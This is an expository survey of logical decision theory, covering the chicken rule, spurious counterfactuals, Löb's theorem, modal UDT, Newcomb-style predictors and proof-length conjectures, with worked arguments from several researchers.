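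To choose correctly, the agent must also prove two conditionals. The first is that if it takes both boxes, the box is empty, which requires showing that the predictor's proofs are correct. The second is that if it takes one box, the box is full, which requires showing that the predictor will find a proof in the time it has. Nesov hoped that an agent that decided early would be simple enough for the predictor to analyze, but listed the formal proof as an open problem.

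Slepnev asked whether the predictor wouldn't simply predict two-boxing. Nesov answered that the predictor should predict one-boxing, and that the agent should be able to infer this only by assuming that it one-boxes. Dai replied that neither he nor Slepnev understood the answer. If the predictor outputs "one-box", simulating the predictor proves this, and the proof's length is proportional to the predictor's running time. An agent that checks all proofs up to a sufficient length must therefore find it. The diagonal step could prevent this only by stopping the predictor from outputting "one-box" at all. Nesov responded that the agent decides too early to find the simulation, and that M is very small compared with what the agent could do.

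Both are right about different agents. Suppose an agent reads proofs of up to 10,200 symbols, and a predictor checks every string of up to 20,000. The record of the predictor's run is then astronomically longer than anything the agent reads, so Dai's objection doesn't apply to this agent, though it does apply to one that uses its full power and reads the whole record. The solution therefore requires the agent to leave most of its advantage unused, and its programmer must know roughly how strong the predictor is to choose M.

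A commenter on *A model of UDT without proof limits* raised a further difficulty, caused by the agent's ordinary chicken rule. If a predictor can prove A() = 1 with a short proof, the agent can find the same proof, extend it to A() ≠ 2 and return 2. So there is no such short proof, and a predictor that checks only short proofs never fills the box. In the example above, the predictor might find a proof with between 10,200 and 20,000 symbols, but nothing guarantees that one exists. Slepnev replied that in his version of the problem the predictor has a stronger formal system than the agent. That system might, for instance, include the consistency of the agent's system as an axiom, and so have a short proof of something the agent can prove only at great length or not at all. This removes the commenter's obstacle, but Slepnev had already proved that his agent fails in this version too.

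Dai's second objection was that the agent can't tell which parts of the world are opponents whose behaviour it should make unpredictable. Dai called this a potentially "show-stopping problem". Nesov replied that the post collected uses of a trick and didn't propose a complete decision procedure, and that perhaps an agent should make all sorts of facts unpredictable, as long as they remain predictable given its action. Nobody had shown that an agent could do this, so the objection still applies to the proposal as a general method.

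*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, by the LessWrong contributor orthonormal, shows that an agent's ability to predict the predictor is not always harmful. In the post, one party searches for longer and the other has stronger axioms, those of ZFC, which proves that PA is sound. The agent looks for a proof that some action yields 1,001,000, then 1,000,000, then 1,000, then 0, and takes the first action for which it finds a proof.

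In the successful case, the agent searches ZFC proofs up to a fixed length, while the predictor searches all PA proofs and fills the box if it finds one that the agent one-boxes. ZFC has a short proof that the agent one-boxes if and only if PA proves that it does. If PA proves that the agent one-boxes, then it does, because PA is sound. Conversely, if the agent one-boxes, PA can prove it by checking the agent's finite computation. The agent can therefore prove that one-boxing yields 1,000,000. It can't prove that any action yields 1,001,000, so it takes one box and finds it full.

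In the other case, the agent and the predictor swap search methods. The agent now searches all PA proofs, so it finds a record of the predictor's finite run and knows the prediction. If the prediction is one-boxing, PA proves that two-boxing yields 1,001,000, and the agent takes both boxes. If the prediction is two-boxing, the highest payoff PA can prove for any action is 1,000, for two-boxing, so the agent again takes both. ZFC has a short proof of this, so the predictor finds it and leaves the box empty.

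*Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* gets the same two outcomes using oracles of different strength instead of time limits, so the difficulty doesn't come from time limits themselves. The agent does well when it trusts a predictor that computes more than it does, and badly when it computes the prediction itself. A commenter on the 2015 post argues that two-boxing may be right in the second case, since the agent's system doesn't prove that the predictor's system is consistent. The commenter also finds it worrying that PA proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 0" but doesn't prove that one-boxing yields a million.

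Dai had met a similar problem earlier and describes it in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*, a collection of old mailing-list posts. Two UDT agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and one has vastly more time than the other. While working out the consequences of its options, the agent with more time is likely to find a proof, by simulation, of what the other does, and it then defects. Dai called this "unintentional simulation". In a related version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs an exact simulation of the agent for 10^100 steps and predicts one-boxing only if the simulation one-boxes within that time. The real agent has 10^200 free steps. If it uses them all, it loses the million even if it eventually one-boxes.

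Dai also described a case that rewards the opposite behaviour. A predictor puts a million dollars in each of a million boxes except the one it expects the agent to choose, so the agent does well by being hard to predict. In all these cases the payoff depends on how the agent reaches its decision, which a theory that compares only outputs leaves out.

In UDT2, Dai's tentative answer, the agent chooses which program to become and how long to think first. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players could become a program K, which simulates the two original players and cooperates if and only if both turn into K within a time limit. The player with more time then gains nothing from simulating the other, since it can prove that the other will defect unless it also adopts K. But there are many programs like K, with different time limits, and two players that chose different ones would both defect. Dai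 had no precise formulation of UDT2 and later said he was not very happy with the idea.

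## 2013 to 2015: what the agent gets wrong about actions it does not take

The chicken rule gives the agent a consistent theory of what follows from each action, including the actions it doesn't take. In Newcomb's problem, these theories contain the right payoffs. Between 2013 and 2015, the LessWrong contributor Karl and Benja Fallenstein described problems in which the theories are consistent but either lack the payoffs the agent needs or contain the wrong ones. The explanation depends on the theories' models, which are the situations in which the theories are true.

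### Where the alternatives come from

A model of PA is a structure that satisfies its axioms. The standard model consists of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Gödel's completeness theorem, which is different from his incompleteness theorems, states that PA proves a statement if and only if the statement is true in every model of PA. So if PA doesn't prove a statement, the statement is false in some model of PA.

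If PA is consistent, it doesn't prove its own consistency, which is the statement that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. It therefore has a model in which "PA is inconsistent" is true, meaning that some number in the model codes such a proof. For each ordinary number, PA proves that it doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1, and everything PA proves is true in the model. The number must therefore be an extra element, larger than every ordinary number. A model with such elements is called nonstandard. On a mathematics blog, Yan Sheng explains that the "proof" coded by this element has nonstandard length and is therefore not a valid proof.

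The agent's program also has an output in these models. Suppose the agent's formal system is PA and PA is sound. An arithmetical formula that means "PA proves X" represents the oracle in PA. This formula is true in the standard model only if X has a real proof, but it can be true in a nonstandard model because of a nonstandard "proof". The value of A() in that nonstandard model is the action the agent would take if such "proofs" counted.

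By the completeness theorem, PA proves "if A() = *a*, then U() = *u*" exactly when U() = *u* in every model of PA in which A() = *a*. So the agent judges an action by what happens in all the models in which it takes that action. The standard model is among them for the action it actually takes, so the value PA proves for that action is correct. The agent judges every other action by nonstandard models alone. The chicken rule guarantees at least one model for each action, since otherwise PA would prove that the agent does not take it.

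Suppose that PA proves a utility for every action, so that the agent doesn't give up. Then if the agent takes a different action in some model than it does in reality, it does so because the chicken rule fires there, meaning that in that model PA "proves" the agent won't take that action. If the rule doesn't fire, the agent gets past step 1, the check for refuted actions. The real proofs also count as proofs in every model, so in step 2 the agent finds the same values as in reality. It can't find a second value for any action, because step 1 would have caught the contradiction. It therefore takes the same action as in reality.

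This does no harm in Newcomb's problem. The agent actually takes one box, and in the models where it takes both, PA "proves" that it doesn't take both. But the code of U doesn't check what PA proves. Both calls to A return 2 in these models, so the second box is empty and U returns 1,000, the right value for two-boxing. The odd reason for the action matters only if the payoff depends on something else that is odd in these models, such as the behaviour of another agent that consults the oracle.

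### Two players that check their actions in a different order

Karl's 2013 case is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two such agents. Slepnev's description of the agent leaves out the order in which step 1 checks the actions. Karl had assumed the order didn't matter, but found that it does.

Each cell below gives the payoff of player A first and that of player A′ second. Karl's argument uses payoffs of 5 and 0 when the players choose differently. The other two values are conventional. Hofstadter (1985), for example, offered twenty friends a version of the game in which two cooperators got $3 each.

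| | A′ cooperates | A′ defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The players have the same program, except that in step 1, A first checks whether PA proves that it does not defect, while A′ first checks whether PA proves that it does not cooperate. Each cooperates with an exact copy of itself, as in Slepnev's result for identical agents.

To see what happens when A plays A′, consider a model in which PA is inconsistent, so that every statement is provable. A first checks defecting, finds a proof in PA that it doesn't defect, and therefore defects. A′ first checks cooperating, finds a proof in PA that it doesn't cooperate, and therefore cooperates. So A gets 5 and A′ gets 0. Everything PA proves is true in this model, so the only value PA can prove for A defecting is 5, and the only value it can prove for A′ cooperating is 0.

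It follows that A′ doesn't cooperate in reality. It would have to find values for both actions and prefer cooperating. But cooperating can only have the value 0, and a defector gets at least 1. A is also stuck:

- If A defected, it would have found a value of 5 for defecting. Because PA is sound, A would really get 5, so A′ would have cooperated, which it doesn't.
- If A cooperated, it would also have found a value of 5 for defecting. No payoff is higher than 5, so A would have defected instead.

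A therefore gives up.

Karl stops here, but A′ gives up as well. Showing this takes a different model, in which PA is consistent but becomes inconsistent if "PA is consistent" is added as an axiom. Such models exist by Gödel's second theorem. In this model, PA "proves" that PA is inconsistent. From the players' code, it then concludes that A defects and A′ cooperates, as they do whenever PA is inconsistent. So it refutes that A cooperates and that A′ defects. It doesn't refute the action either player checks first, since that would make it inconsistent. Each player therefore passes its first check and takes the action it checks second. A cooperates, A′ defects, and A′ gets 5. So the only value PA can prove for A′ defecting is 5. If A′ really defected because of that proof, A would have to cooperate, but A gives up instead.

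The two programs differ only in the order of two checks, and neither check ever fires in reality. In the discussion under *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, Slepnev had said that swapping the two actions should affect only the chicken stage of his agent. In Karl's case, a difference at that stage is enough to make cooperation impossible.

Slepnev answered that he had only claimed cooperation for identical agents. He asked whether you should cooperate with a version of yourself that has an innocent-looking modification, even though you can't prove that it won't exploit you. One could design families of agents that cooperate with each other, but someone has to decide how different the members may be. Slepnev thought that UDT was essentially a theory for a single player who looks for exact logical counterparts of itself in the world, and that games between different players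 probably needed a big new idea. This is a fair defence of his theorem, but restricting it to identical agents makes it less useful, because a programmer who writes the same agent twice could easily list the actions in a different order.

### The first action checked

Karl's argument generalises to any universe. Let *a* be the action that the agent checks first, and let M be a model of PA in which PA is inconsistent. In M, PA refutes *a*, so the agent takes *a* at once. Let *u* be the value of U() in M. PA cannot prove that *a* leads to any value other than *u*, because that would be false in M.

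So what the agent can conclude about its first action depends on what the whole universe does in a model M where every statement is provable. In Newcomb's problem, this is harmless, because one-boxing yields a million in M too. In Karl's game, the opponent acts differently in M than it would if it were reasoning normally, and the agent can't ignore the difference.

Wei Dai suggested avoiding the problem by dropping the chicken rule. He preferred the variant that looks for lower bounds on utility, which works even with infinitely many actions. To remove that variant's time limit, he proposed a stronger oracle, which gives the final output of a machine that can revise its output as it runs, provided the output eventually settles. With this oracle, the agent can consider all theorems of the right form at once. It takes the action with the highest *u*, or returns an error if there is no highest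 *u*.

Karl replied that Löb's theorem makes this agent fail:

```
1. Suppose that PA proves that the agent returns an error.
2. Then PA proves A() ≠ a for every action a.
3. So PA proves "if A() = a, then U() is at least u"
   for every a and every u, however large.
4. There is no highest u, so the agent returns an error.
```

PA can verify this reasoning from the agent's code, so it proves "if PA proves that the agent returns an error, then the agent returns an error". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that the agent returns an error. Since PA is sound, the agent does return an error. The argument doesn't use U's code, so the agent fails in every universe, including those where an ordinary search would have found the right action within a few pages of proofs.

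Dai agreed, and said he didn't know how to fix the agent without adding something equivalent to the chicken rule. He then suggested keeping the rule but, instead of checking the actions one by one, having the agent go through all the theorems of PA and take the first action that any of them refutes. Karl answered that this doesn't remove the difficulty. If PA can prove that both players would always refute the same action first, they can cooperate. If it can't, there is a model in which they refute different actions first, and the argument about A and A′ applies again. Karl said that however one writes the agent, PA has a model in which every statement is provable, and the agent's behaviour depends on what happens in that model, because PA proves only statements that are true in it.

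### Modal UDT

Fallenstein's problem is easiest to state for modal UDT, which Slepnev had devised by 2014. This version of the theory uses provability logic, a modal logic for investigating what arithmetical theories can express about their own provability (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Provability Logic*). □X means "PA proves X". The other symbols are ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", → for "if … then" and ↔ for "if and only if".

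*From halting oracles to modal logic* shows how to translate an agent with an oracle into this language. Its example is a universe that returns 10 if the agent takes action 1 and 5 otherwise. The agent asks whether PA proves that action 1 yields 10, and takes action 1 if so. Otherwise it takes action 2. Let *a* stand for "the agent takes action 1" and *u* for "U() = 10". The code of the two programs then gives two formulas:

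```
a ↔ □(a → u)
u ↔ a
```

Substituting the second into the first yields *a* ↔ □(*a* → *a*). PA proves *a* → *a*, because every statement implies itself. The right-hand side is therefore true, so the agent takes action 1 and gets 10.

The agent's formula mentions the universe only inside a box, because the agent can reason about the universe but can't run it. The universe can run the agent, so the universe's formula may mention the agent outside a box. A theorem of provability logic guarantees that such formulas have a solution, and that PA can prove any two solutions equivalent. The agent's action is therefore well defined, even though the two programs refer to each other. A computer can work out the solution, so these cases don't require an actual oracle.

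For any number of actions and outcomes, modal UDT works like this:

```
1. Go through the outcomes from best to worst.
   For each outcome, go through the actions in order.
   If PA proves "if I take this action, I get this outcome",
   take the action and stop.
2. If there is no such proof, take a default action.
```

This program has no explicit chicken rule, but it usually behaves as if it had one. If PA refuted an action, it would also prove that the action leads to the best outcome, since anything follows from a false assumption. The agent looks for proofs about the best outcome first, so it would take the refuted action unless it found such a proof for an action earlier in the order. If PA is sound, it can therefore refute an action only when the agent gets the best outcome by taking another one. In the example above, PA refutes action 2, but the agent loses nothing because it already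 gets 10.

### Fallenstein's problem

In 2015, Fallenstein described a problem with two actions and three outcomes, which we can value at 10, 5 and 0. Action 2 always yields 5. Action 1 yields 10, unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1, in which case it yields 0. A1 and A2 stand for "the agent takes action 1" and "the agent takes action 2".

```
best outcome (10):    A1 ∧ ¬□¬A1
middle outcome (5):   A2
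worst outcome (0):    A1 ∧ □¬A1
```

Taking action 1 seems clearly right. PA is sound, so it never proves that an agent won't take an action that the agent does take. Any agent that takes action 1 therefore gets 10, including a program that always takes action 1 without any reasoning. For this program, the condition for the best outcome reduces to "PA is consistent", which is true.

Modal UDT takes action 2 and gets 5. The proof centres on the statement A1 → □¬A1, or "if the agent takes action 1, then PA proves that it doesn't". Call this statement C. It sounds absurd, but PA can prove it with Löb's theorem:

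```
1. Suppose that PA proves C.
2. Then PA proves "if A1, then the worst outcome".
3. PA also proves "if A2, then the middle outcome".
4. So if A1, then PA proves "if A1, then the best outcome"
   or "if A1, then the middle outcome".
5. So if A1, then PA proves ¬A1.
```

Line 2 follows because the worst outcome occurs when the agent takes action 1 even though PA refutes that action. Line 3 follows directly from the definition of the problem. Line 4 depends on the order of the agent's search. Because of line 3, the search stops no later than when the agent considers action 2 and the middle outcome. If the agent takes action 1, it must have stopped earlier, at a proof that action 1 leads to the best or the middle outcome. Line 5 follows from that proof and line 2. Together they mean that PA assigns two different outcomes to action 1, and since only one can occur, PA refutes action 1.

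Line 5 is C itself, so PA proves that if PA proves C, then C is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C.

PA is sound, so C is true. If the agent took action 1, PA would therefore prove that the agent doesn't take action 1. That theorem would be false, which contradicts PA's soundness, so the agent takes action 2.

The result makes sense in terms of models. In reality, the agent doesn't take action 1. It does so only in models where PA "proves" that it doesn't and the implicit chicken rule has fired. The payoff in this problem depends on whether there is such a proof, and action 1 yields 0 in all these models, so PA proves that action 1 yields 0. Adding an explicit chicken rule doesn't help, because C still follows. If the rule makes the agent take action 1, PA has refuted action 1, and if the agent takes it for any other reason, the proof above applies.

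A stronger system does help with this problem. Suppose the agent searches for proofs in PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent", while the payoff still depends on what PA alone proves. If PA refuted action 1, the stronger system would refute it too, and would therefore prove that action 1 yields 10. The agent looks for that proof first, so it would take action 1. PA could prove this, so it would both prove and refute that the agent takes action 1, which would make PA inconsistent. This argument can be carried out in the stronger system, which has PA's consistency as an axiom and so proves that PA doesn't refute action 1. It then proves that action 1 yields 10, and the agent takes it. But Fallenstein notes that one can define an analogous problem for any stronger system by making the payoff depend on what that system proves.

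### Reasoning backwards from the action

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a simpler problem with the same fault. Action 2 yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2.

PA is consistent, so one would expect action 1 to yield 10. But PA proves that it yields 0. Within PA, suppose that the agent takes action 1:

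```
1. The search succeeded, so PA proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 10".
2. PA can verify that it proves this, so PA proves A() = 1.
3. So PA proves U() = 10.
4. U() = 10 requires PA to be consistent, so PA proves
   that PA is consistent.
5. By Gödel's second theorem, PA is inconsistent.
6. So U() = 0.
```

This is the only payoff PA proves for action 1. PA has a model in which PA is inconsistent. In that model, the agent's search succeeds trivially, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 0. So PA proves neither that action 1 yields 10 nor that the agent doesn't take action 1. In reality, the agent takes action 2 and gets 5.

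This way of evaluating actions implies that arithmetic would have been inconsistent if the agent had taken action 1. The post argues that even someone who is unsure whether to trust ordinary intuitions about such strange cases should give some weight to both 10 and 0, and that it would be surprising if the correct method were certain of 0, the less plausible answer.

The post also identifies where the proof goes wrong as an account of consequences. Line 1 infers from the agent's action that its search succeeded. The search causes the action, so this reasoning runs from effect to cause. It is logically valid, but it doesn't tell the agent what its action would bring about. In causal diagrams, one handles this by cutting the arrows that lead into the action before working out its effects, so that a supposed change in the action changes only what comes after it. Nobody had a good equivalent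 for logical proofs. The chicken rule doesn't supply one, since it still lets the agent infer why it must have acted.

The post challenges Scott Garrabrant's conjecture that proof lengths can separate real consequences from spurious ones. To test this for an ordinary program, it limits the agent's search to proofs of length up to *n*. PA can then prove both values for action 1, but the proof of 0 is short, growing only logarithmically with *n*, while every proof of 10 is longer than *n*. The gap widens as *n* increases. Slepnev's self-fulfilling proofs had already shown that the spurious proof can be shorter. Here, preferring short proofs fails even though the agent never refutes its own action within the search limit.

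### Why this is worse than an "evil" problem

The LessWrong contributor drnickbone had already shown that for every decision theory, there is a problem designed to make it lose. Fallenstein later gave a version in provability logic and called these problems "evil". An evil problem computes what a particular theory T would do in it, then gives the best prize to any agent that acts differently from T and the second-best prize to any agent that acts like T. If T takes action 1, for example, a program that always takes action 2 gets the best prize, while T gets the second-best. The problem is still fair in Slepnev's sense, since the payoff depends only on the action.

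Fallenstein doesn't think evil problems are as serious, because they show that a different program would have done better, not that the same program would have done better by returning a different action. If T had returned action 2, the problem's calculation of what T does would also have returned action 2, and T would again have received the second-best prize, so it had no better option. In Fallenstein's own problem, the agent did have a better option, since it would have received 10 by taking action 1.

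In some problems, the agent also can't know what its actions lead to. Suppose action 1 is rewarded if PA is consistent and action 2 is rewarded if it isn't. PA can't prove what either action yields, so modal UDT takes its default action, which may be the wrong one. Fallenstein accepts this kind of failure because the agent can tell from the absence of a proof that it may do badly.

Fallenstein defined a precise test for when an action leads to an outcome. PA must prove that if the agent takes the action, the outcome occurs, and PA must not prove that the agent doesn't take the action. The second condition excludes conditionals that are only vacuously true. If every action passes the test for some outcome, modal UDT chooses an action that leads to the best of these outcomes, so its choice is optimal by this standard.

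In Fallenstein's problem, both actions pass the test. Action 2 leads to 5, and PA doesn't refute it because the agent takes it. PA proves that action 1 leads to 0, but doesn't refute action 1 either. If it did, it would also prove that action 1 leads to 10, and the agent would take action 1. So the test gives the agent a value of 5 for action 2 and a mistaken value of 0 for action 1, and doesn't reveal the mistake. The agent then compares the two values correctly and takes action 2.

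The best defence of the agent is that the problem is unfair, because the payoff depends on what PA can prove about the agent as well as on what the agent does. Fallenstein thought this probably put the problem outside the scope of the optimality theorem for modal UDT. In fact, the payoff depends only on the action, since every program that takes action 1 gets 10 and every program that takes action 2 gets 5, but PA can't prove this. Payoffs that depend on proofs are also common in this literature. For example, Newcomb predictors often fill the box only if they can prove that the agent will one-box. The defence therefore excuses the agent's loss better than it excuses the false value that the agent assigns to action 1.

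### Picturing a number before choosing it

Chris Leong later argued that an agent can meet spurious counterfactuals without first proving which action it will take. In Leong's variant of the 5-and-10 problem, the agent pictures a number only just before it chooses, and the number it pictures is the one it is about to choose. With scans of the agent's brain, one might prove that it will picture 5 without first proving that it will take 5. One can also prove that if it takes 10, it will first picture 10. If it took 10, it would then picture both numbers, which contradicts the description of the agent. From this contradiction, one can prove that taking 10 gives any payoff. Leong says that the chicken rule doesn't prevent this, because the agent has only proved something correlated with its choice. The same thing can happen with a perfect predictor, if one can prove from the scans and the predictor's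 design that it will predict 5.

Leong's case doesn't work as an objection to Slepnev's agent. If the assumption that the agent takes 10 leads to a contradiction, then S proves that the agent doesn't take 10. The oracle covers every proof, including those that use claims about mental images, so the agent would find this proof in step 1 and take 10. A sound S therefore can't prove that the agent will picture 5, for the same reason that it can't prove how much the agent wins in Newcomb's problem. An agent without an oracle also avoids the problem if its first search is long enough to include the combined proof. The case does defeat a weaker agent that looks only for direct predictions of its action and doesn't work out what its other beliefs imply.

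The case is harder to dismiss if the scans are evidence that the agent receives before it decides. To use the evidence, the agent would have to add it to S. If the scans imply that the agent will take 5, the enlarged system proves that it won't take 10, so the agent takes 10 and the evidence is false. An agent that follows the chicken rule therefore can't reason from true information that implies which action it will take. Its designer has to keep such information out of S, and Slepnev's proofs assume that S is sound without showing how to do this.

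Leong's wider complaint is that the chicken rule is a hack, because it blocks one kind of contradiction without defining how to construct a counterfactual. Fallenstein's problem supports this complaint better than the case of the pictured number does, because in Fallenstein's problem the agent gets the wrong value for the action it doesn't take even though no contradiction arises for the rule to block.

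## 2014 to 2026: whether the rule is needed, and what could replace it

If the chicken rule is a hack, a better-designed agent might not need it. Since 2014, researchers have tried to find out what goes wrong when an agent lacks the rule, and whether something less peculiar could replace it.

### The value the agent looks for first

Benson-Tilsen studied an agent that has a provability oracle but no chicken rule. For each action, the agent uses the oracle to check the possible utilities in a fixed order, and records the first one that PA proves the action yields. It then takes the action with the highest recorded utility. He proved that the agent's choice depends only on each action's true utility and the utility the agent checks first for that action.

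In the universes he considers, the value the agent records for an action is always either the first value it looks for or the true one. PA proves the true utility of every action in these universes, so if the agent records a different value, PA has proved two values for that action and therefore proves that the agent doesn't take it. PA then proves every value for the action, including the first one the agent looked for, so the search must have stopped at that value.

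To work out the choice, Benson-Tilsen says that one action dominates another if its true utility and its first value are both higher than the other action's first value. With two actions, the agent takes the worse one if it dominates the better one, and otherwise takes the better one. In the 5-and-10 problem, this gives the following results:

| First value for taking 5 | First value for taking 10 | Does taking 5 dominate? | Action |
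|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | Yes | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | No | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | No, because 2 is less than 3 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | No, because 5 is less than 1,000,000 | 10 |

The first row is the case where Löb's theorem makes the agent take 5. In the third row, the first value for taking 10 is too low, but the agent still takes 10. PA can't rule out that PA itself is inconsistent and refutes both actions, in which case the agent would record 2 and 3 and take 10. So PA can't prove that the agent would take 5 if PA refuted taking 10, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

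With more than two actions, exactly one action dominates every better action without any worse action dominating it. The agent takes that one.

### The only safe order

In the last row, the agent starts with a value that neither action can have. If PA refuted an action, it would also prove that the action yields a million. The agent would record a million and take that action, or another refuted action with the same recorded value. PA would then have proved something false, so if PA is sound, it refutes neither action and the agent records only true values. This gives the chicken rule without a separate clause, because a refuted action would seem to be worth an impossible amount and the agent would take it.

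Benson-Tilsen proves that this is the only search order that guarantees the best action whatever the true utilities are. The first value for every action must be at least as high as any utility the universe could return. If there is no upper limit on utilities, the agent needs a formal symbol for infinity. A lower first value can lead the agent to a worse action. Suppose the agent looks for 1,000 first under action *a* and for 2,000 first under action *b*, and that *a* yields 5,000 and *b* yields 1,500. Both 1,500 and 2,000 are greater than 1,000, so *b* dominates *a*, and the agent takes *b*.

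This theorem covers only agents that search in the way described. A broader result of November 2014 covers any agent that learns about the universe solely by asking whether PA proves that a given action yields a given utility, provided that it reaches a decision whatever the answers are. For two actions, the argument goes like this:

```
1. Suppose the oracle answers "yes" to every question, as it would
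   if PA were inconsistent. The agent still takes some action, x.
2. Suppose instead that PA refutes only the other action, y,
   and that the agent takes x here too.
3. Then the agent takes x whenever PA refutes y.
4. PA can verify line 3, so by Löb's theorem PA proves A() ≠ y.
5. So the agent takes x.
```

The argument doesn't depend on the true value of *y*, so the agent takes *x* no matter how much *y* is worth. An agent that does as well as possible in every simple universe must therefore take *y* when PA refutes only *y*, as the chicken rule requires.

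Both results assume that the payoff depends only on the action and that PA can prove what each action yields. This excludes Karl's game between two agents with oracles, where PA may prove no useful payoffs. So this kind of agent needs the rule to handle easy problems, but the rule may not be enough for hard ones. Benson-Tilsen takes his theorem as small evidence that an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs must severely limit its self-knowledge. He sees this as a reason to study agents that are uncertain about logic.

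### Modal UDT and its optimality theorem

Modal UDT has no explicit chicken rule, but it looks for proofs of the best outcome first. With finitely many outcomes, this has the same effect as starting with an impossibly high value.

In 2023, a LessWrong contributor who had not heard of the rule reinvented it for an agent without an oracle. This agent searches longer and longer proofs about an action until it finds the action's utility, but takes the action immediately if it first finds a proof that it won't. If PA is consistent, any proof that the agent won't take the action must therefore be longer than the proof of the action's utility. Nesov pointed out that the chicken rule already existed, and another reply added that the formulation in provability logic doesn't need it, though this is true only of the explicit clause.

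The contributor also suggested, partly as a joke, that people try the method themselves. They would consider each option in turn and immediately choose any that they concluded they would definitely not choose. It is wise to list the acceptable options first, because otherwise someone who concludes that they would never scream in public has to scream.

Modal UDT also has an optimality theorem for decision problems that are provably extensional, meaning that PA proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. For each such problem, there is a true axiom that, when added to PA, makes modal UDT get the best outcome available to any agent. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* builds on this earlier theorem. The simplest such axiom lists what each action really leads to. With it, the agent can prove that some action leads to the best available outcome. It can't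 stop earlier at a proof that an action leads to something better, because it would then take that action and, since the enlarged system is sound, really get an outcome that no agent can get.

The improved theorem compares modal UDT with any rival decision theory expressible in provability logic. On a provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as the rival if modal UDT's formal system can prove which action the rival takes and what outcome it gets. Since the problem is provably extensional, the system can also prove that modal UDT would get the same outcome by taking the same action. The agent searches through the outcomes from best to worst, so it stops at this proof or at one for an outcome at least as good.

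According to a comment under the post, for every problem of this kind, some axiom in an infinite series of consistency axioms is strong enough to replace the special axiom. The weakest is that PA is consistent, the next is that PA doesn't prove its own inconsistency, and the next is that PA doesn't prove that it proves its own inconsistency.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a problem in which action 1 yields 10 only if PA is consistent. An agent that uses PA alone makes the wrong choice. If we add the axiom "PA is consistent", modal UDT can prove that action 1 yields 10, and it takes action 1.

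The theorem's weakness is that one chooses the axiom after seeing the problem. No single axiom works for every provably extensional problem, because each version of modal UDT loses on the "evil" problem designed for it. A programmer who doesn't know what problems an agent will face can't be sure the axiom is strong enough. The theorem also isn't a reason to prefer the version without an explicit chicken clause, since according to the same comment thread, the result should also hold for a version that plays chicken.

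The theorem doesn't extend to problems in which someone predicts the agent by proof. Suppose one problem gives a reward if PA proves that the agent takes action 1, and another if PA proves that it takes action 2. A program that always takes the rewarded action can win either problem, but no agent written in provability logic can win both. If PA were inconsistent, all the agent's questions about provability would have the answer "yes", so it would act the same way in both problems. PA can prove this. Winning both would require PA to prove that the agent acts differently in the two problems. PA would then also prove its own consistency, which is impossible if PA is consistent.

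### Sorting conditionals by proof length

Instead of preventing spurious conditionals, one could try to recognise them. Garrabrant conjectured that Q is a genuine consequence of P if the shortest proof of "if P, then Q" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "if P, then not Q". He proposed this at a workshop on decision theory, where most participants thought it couldn't be right. When they failed to find a counterexample, they began to call it the "Trolljecture". Garrabrant left the formal system unspecified because he didn't want critics to rely on a fact that has no proof in PA but a very short one in a stronger system.

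The problem about PA's consistency refuted the conjecture, because PA proves only the wrong payoff for action 1. *Proof length and logical counterfactuals revisited* tries to rescue the idea by changing the axioms. We think that action 1 would have yielded 10 because we think that PA is consistent, so the post adds this belief to the axioms. For a set of axioms T, let *d*(Q) be the length of the shortest proof of Q from T. The post then gives Q this score:

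```
score(Q) = d(not Q) / (d(not Q) + d(Q))
```

The score matters when T is inconsistent and so proves both Q and "not Q". If the shortest proof of Q has 100 symbols and the shortest proof of "not Q" has 9,900, Q scores 0.99. In the problem about PA's consistency, T consists of PA and the statements "PA is consistent" and "the agent takes action 1". T has a short proof, from the code of U, that the payoff is 10. A proof that the payoff is 0 needs Gödel's second theorem, so it should be longer, which would give 10 the higher score.

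The score also reflects how far one can reason from a false assumption. If every contradiction in T has a very long proof, scores can come close to 0 or 1. For example, a mathematician can say a good deal about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, because the theorem's proof is long, but can say little about what would follow if 1 + 1 were 3, because that assumption quickly leads to a contradiction.

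Sam Eisenstat, who had found the first counterexample, then found another. Let X be a mathematical statement with no short proof and no short refutation. Action 1 yields 10 if X is true and 0 if X is false, while action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 1 only if it finds a short proof in PA that action 1 yields 10. No such proof exists, because it would lead to a short proof of X, so the agent takes action 2.

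If PA is sound and the agent takes action 1, then it must have found a correct proof that action 1 yields 10, so the payoff is 10. This argument is short and works even if X is false, in which case action 1 would have yielded 0. A proof that the payoff is 0 should be long, because it would have to refute X. The score therefore favours 10 whether X is true or false. As in the first counterexample, the argument runs backwards from the action to what must have caused it.

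This version of the score assumes that PA is sound, which is stronger than assuming consistency, but according to an update to the post, the revived conjecture fails too. One commenter still considered it the best available candidate. *Counterfactual Induction* later used proof lengths to define what happens in impossible worlds, in a variant of logical induction, which is a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The variant gives well-defined answers, but Eisenstat's examples show that well-defined answers based on proof length can be wrong.

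### Actions with probability zero

Slepnev once remarked that the chicken rule had disappeared from the modal version of his agent, and that he could no longer remember why it had been needed. Another participant replied that it was still useful for an agent that reasons with probabilities. In the probabilistic UDT that Benson-Tilsen describes, the agent evaluates an action by conditioning on the statement that it takes the action. The probability of utility *u* given action *a* is

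```
P(u | a) = P(a and u) / P(a)
```

If the agent is certain that it won't take *a*, this is 0 divided by 0, so *a* has no defined value. In the proof-based version, by contrast, a refuted action provably has every value.

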